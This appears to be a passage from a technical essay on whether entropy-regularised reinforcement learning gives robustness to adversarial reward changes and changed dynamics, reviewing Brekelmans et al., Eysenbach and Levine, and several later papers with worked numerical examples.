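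### An adversary that changes rewards

The link between entropy and robustness is exact when the adversary changes the rewards but not the dynamics. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) analyse a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy π₀. If π₀ is uniform over actions, this penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant, so the best policy is the same.

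In each state, the imagined adversary can lower the reward for action a by Δ(a), where negative values are increases, provided that:

Σ π₀(a)·exp( Δ(a)/τ ) ≤ 1

The constraint on reward changes forces the adversary to balance any decrease in one action's reward with an increase in another's. Its worst choice is to subtract Δ(a) = τ·log( π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ), which lowers the reward of actions that are more likely under π than under π₀. The policy's return is at least the value of the penalised objective under every permitted reward function.

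In Eysenbach and Levine's example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. At τ = 1, the best policy picks the better action 73% of the time. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both are worth 1.62 and changing the policy's action probabilities would not increase its expected reward.

With plain entropy and no reference policy, the same calculation raises both rewards to 2.31. Brekelmans and colleagues object that such a policy is "robust" only to increases in reward. The constraint without π₀ also excludes the original rewards. Eysenbach and Levine used it and concluded, surprisingly, that a higher temperature shrinks the set of rewards. When π₀ is included, a higher temperature enlarges the set.

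The same issue affects one of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments. On four simulated control tasks, only maximum-entropy training did well against the worst-case reward, r − log π. The expected total of that reward is the ordinary return plus the policy's entropy, so the test scored the policies on essentially the quantity that maximum-entropy training maximises.

For a fixed policy, changed dynamics have the same effect as a changed reward, so the reward adversary's set includes some changes in dynamics, but it excludes many ordinary ones. Suppose mopping the tiles lowers their value by 1.5 and leaves the carpet as it was. With a uniform reference policy, the left-hand side of the constraint is 0.5·exp(1.5/τ) + 0.5, which exceeds 1 for every τ, so no entropy weight brings the wet floor into the set. At τ = 1, the hedging robot earns only 8.38 on the wet floor, which is less than the penalised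 objective of 9.28. Mixing the routes helps on the wet floor, but the reward guarantee doesn't cover this case.

Brekelmans and colleagues point to a different kind of regularisation for changed dynamics. Derman, Geist and Mannor showed that penalising the policy gives robustness to changes in rewards, but robustness to changes in transitions requires a penalty on the value function.

### Later results on regularisation

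*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a stronger negative result, that an entropy bonus on the policy, on the distribution of visited states, or on both cannot solve any robust problem with uncertain transitions. This is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's claim, because maximising a lower bound on the robust objective need not maximise the objective itself. The paper also proves that state entropy, which rewards a policy for spreading its visits over many states, gives a nontrivial lower bound on performance under changed transitions.

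The size of an uncertainty set may not show how much protection it gives. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual reward sets contain many reward functions that rank all policies identically. In its simplest example, two actions lead to the same next state, so only the difference between their rewards matters, and a square of possible reward pairs reduces to a line. An adversary that learns from noisy estimates can waste updates moving between equivalent rewards. Liu and colleagues keep one reward function from each equivalent group and report higher returns and faster training, but their method protects against misspecified rewards, not changed dynamics.

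Eysenbach and Levine's analysis also assumes that the policy sees the full state. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests the result might extend to partial observation if the state is replaced by a probability distribution over what the robot can't see. The uncertainty set would then have to apply to changes in those distributions, which are harder to relate to a physical disturbance.

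An entropy bonus may be more useful for safety than for return. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), policies trained with an entropy bonus and large penalties for failure stayed safe under stronger action noise than in training. One plausible reason is that the bonus favours states where a wrong action does no harm. A robot at the edge of a drop has few safe actions, so it can earn little entropy without risking the penalty, whereas a robot further back can act almost at random.
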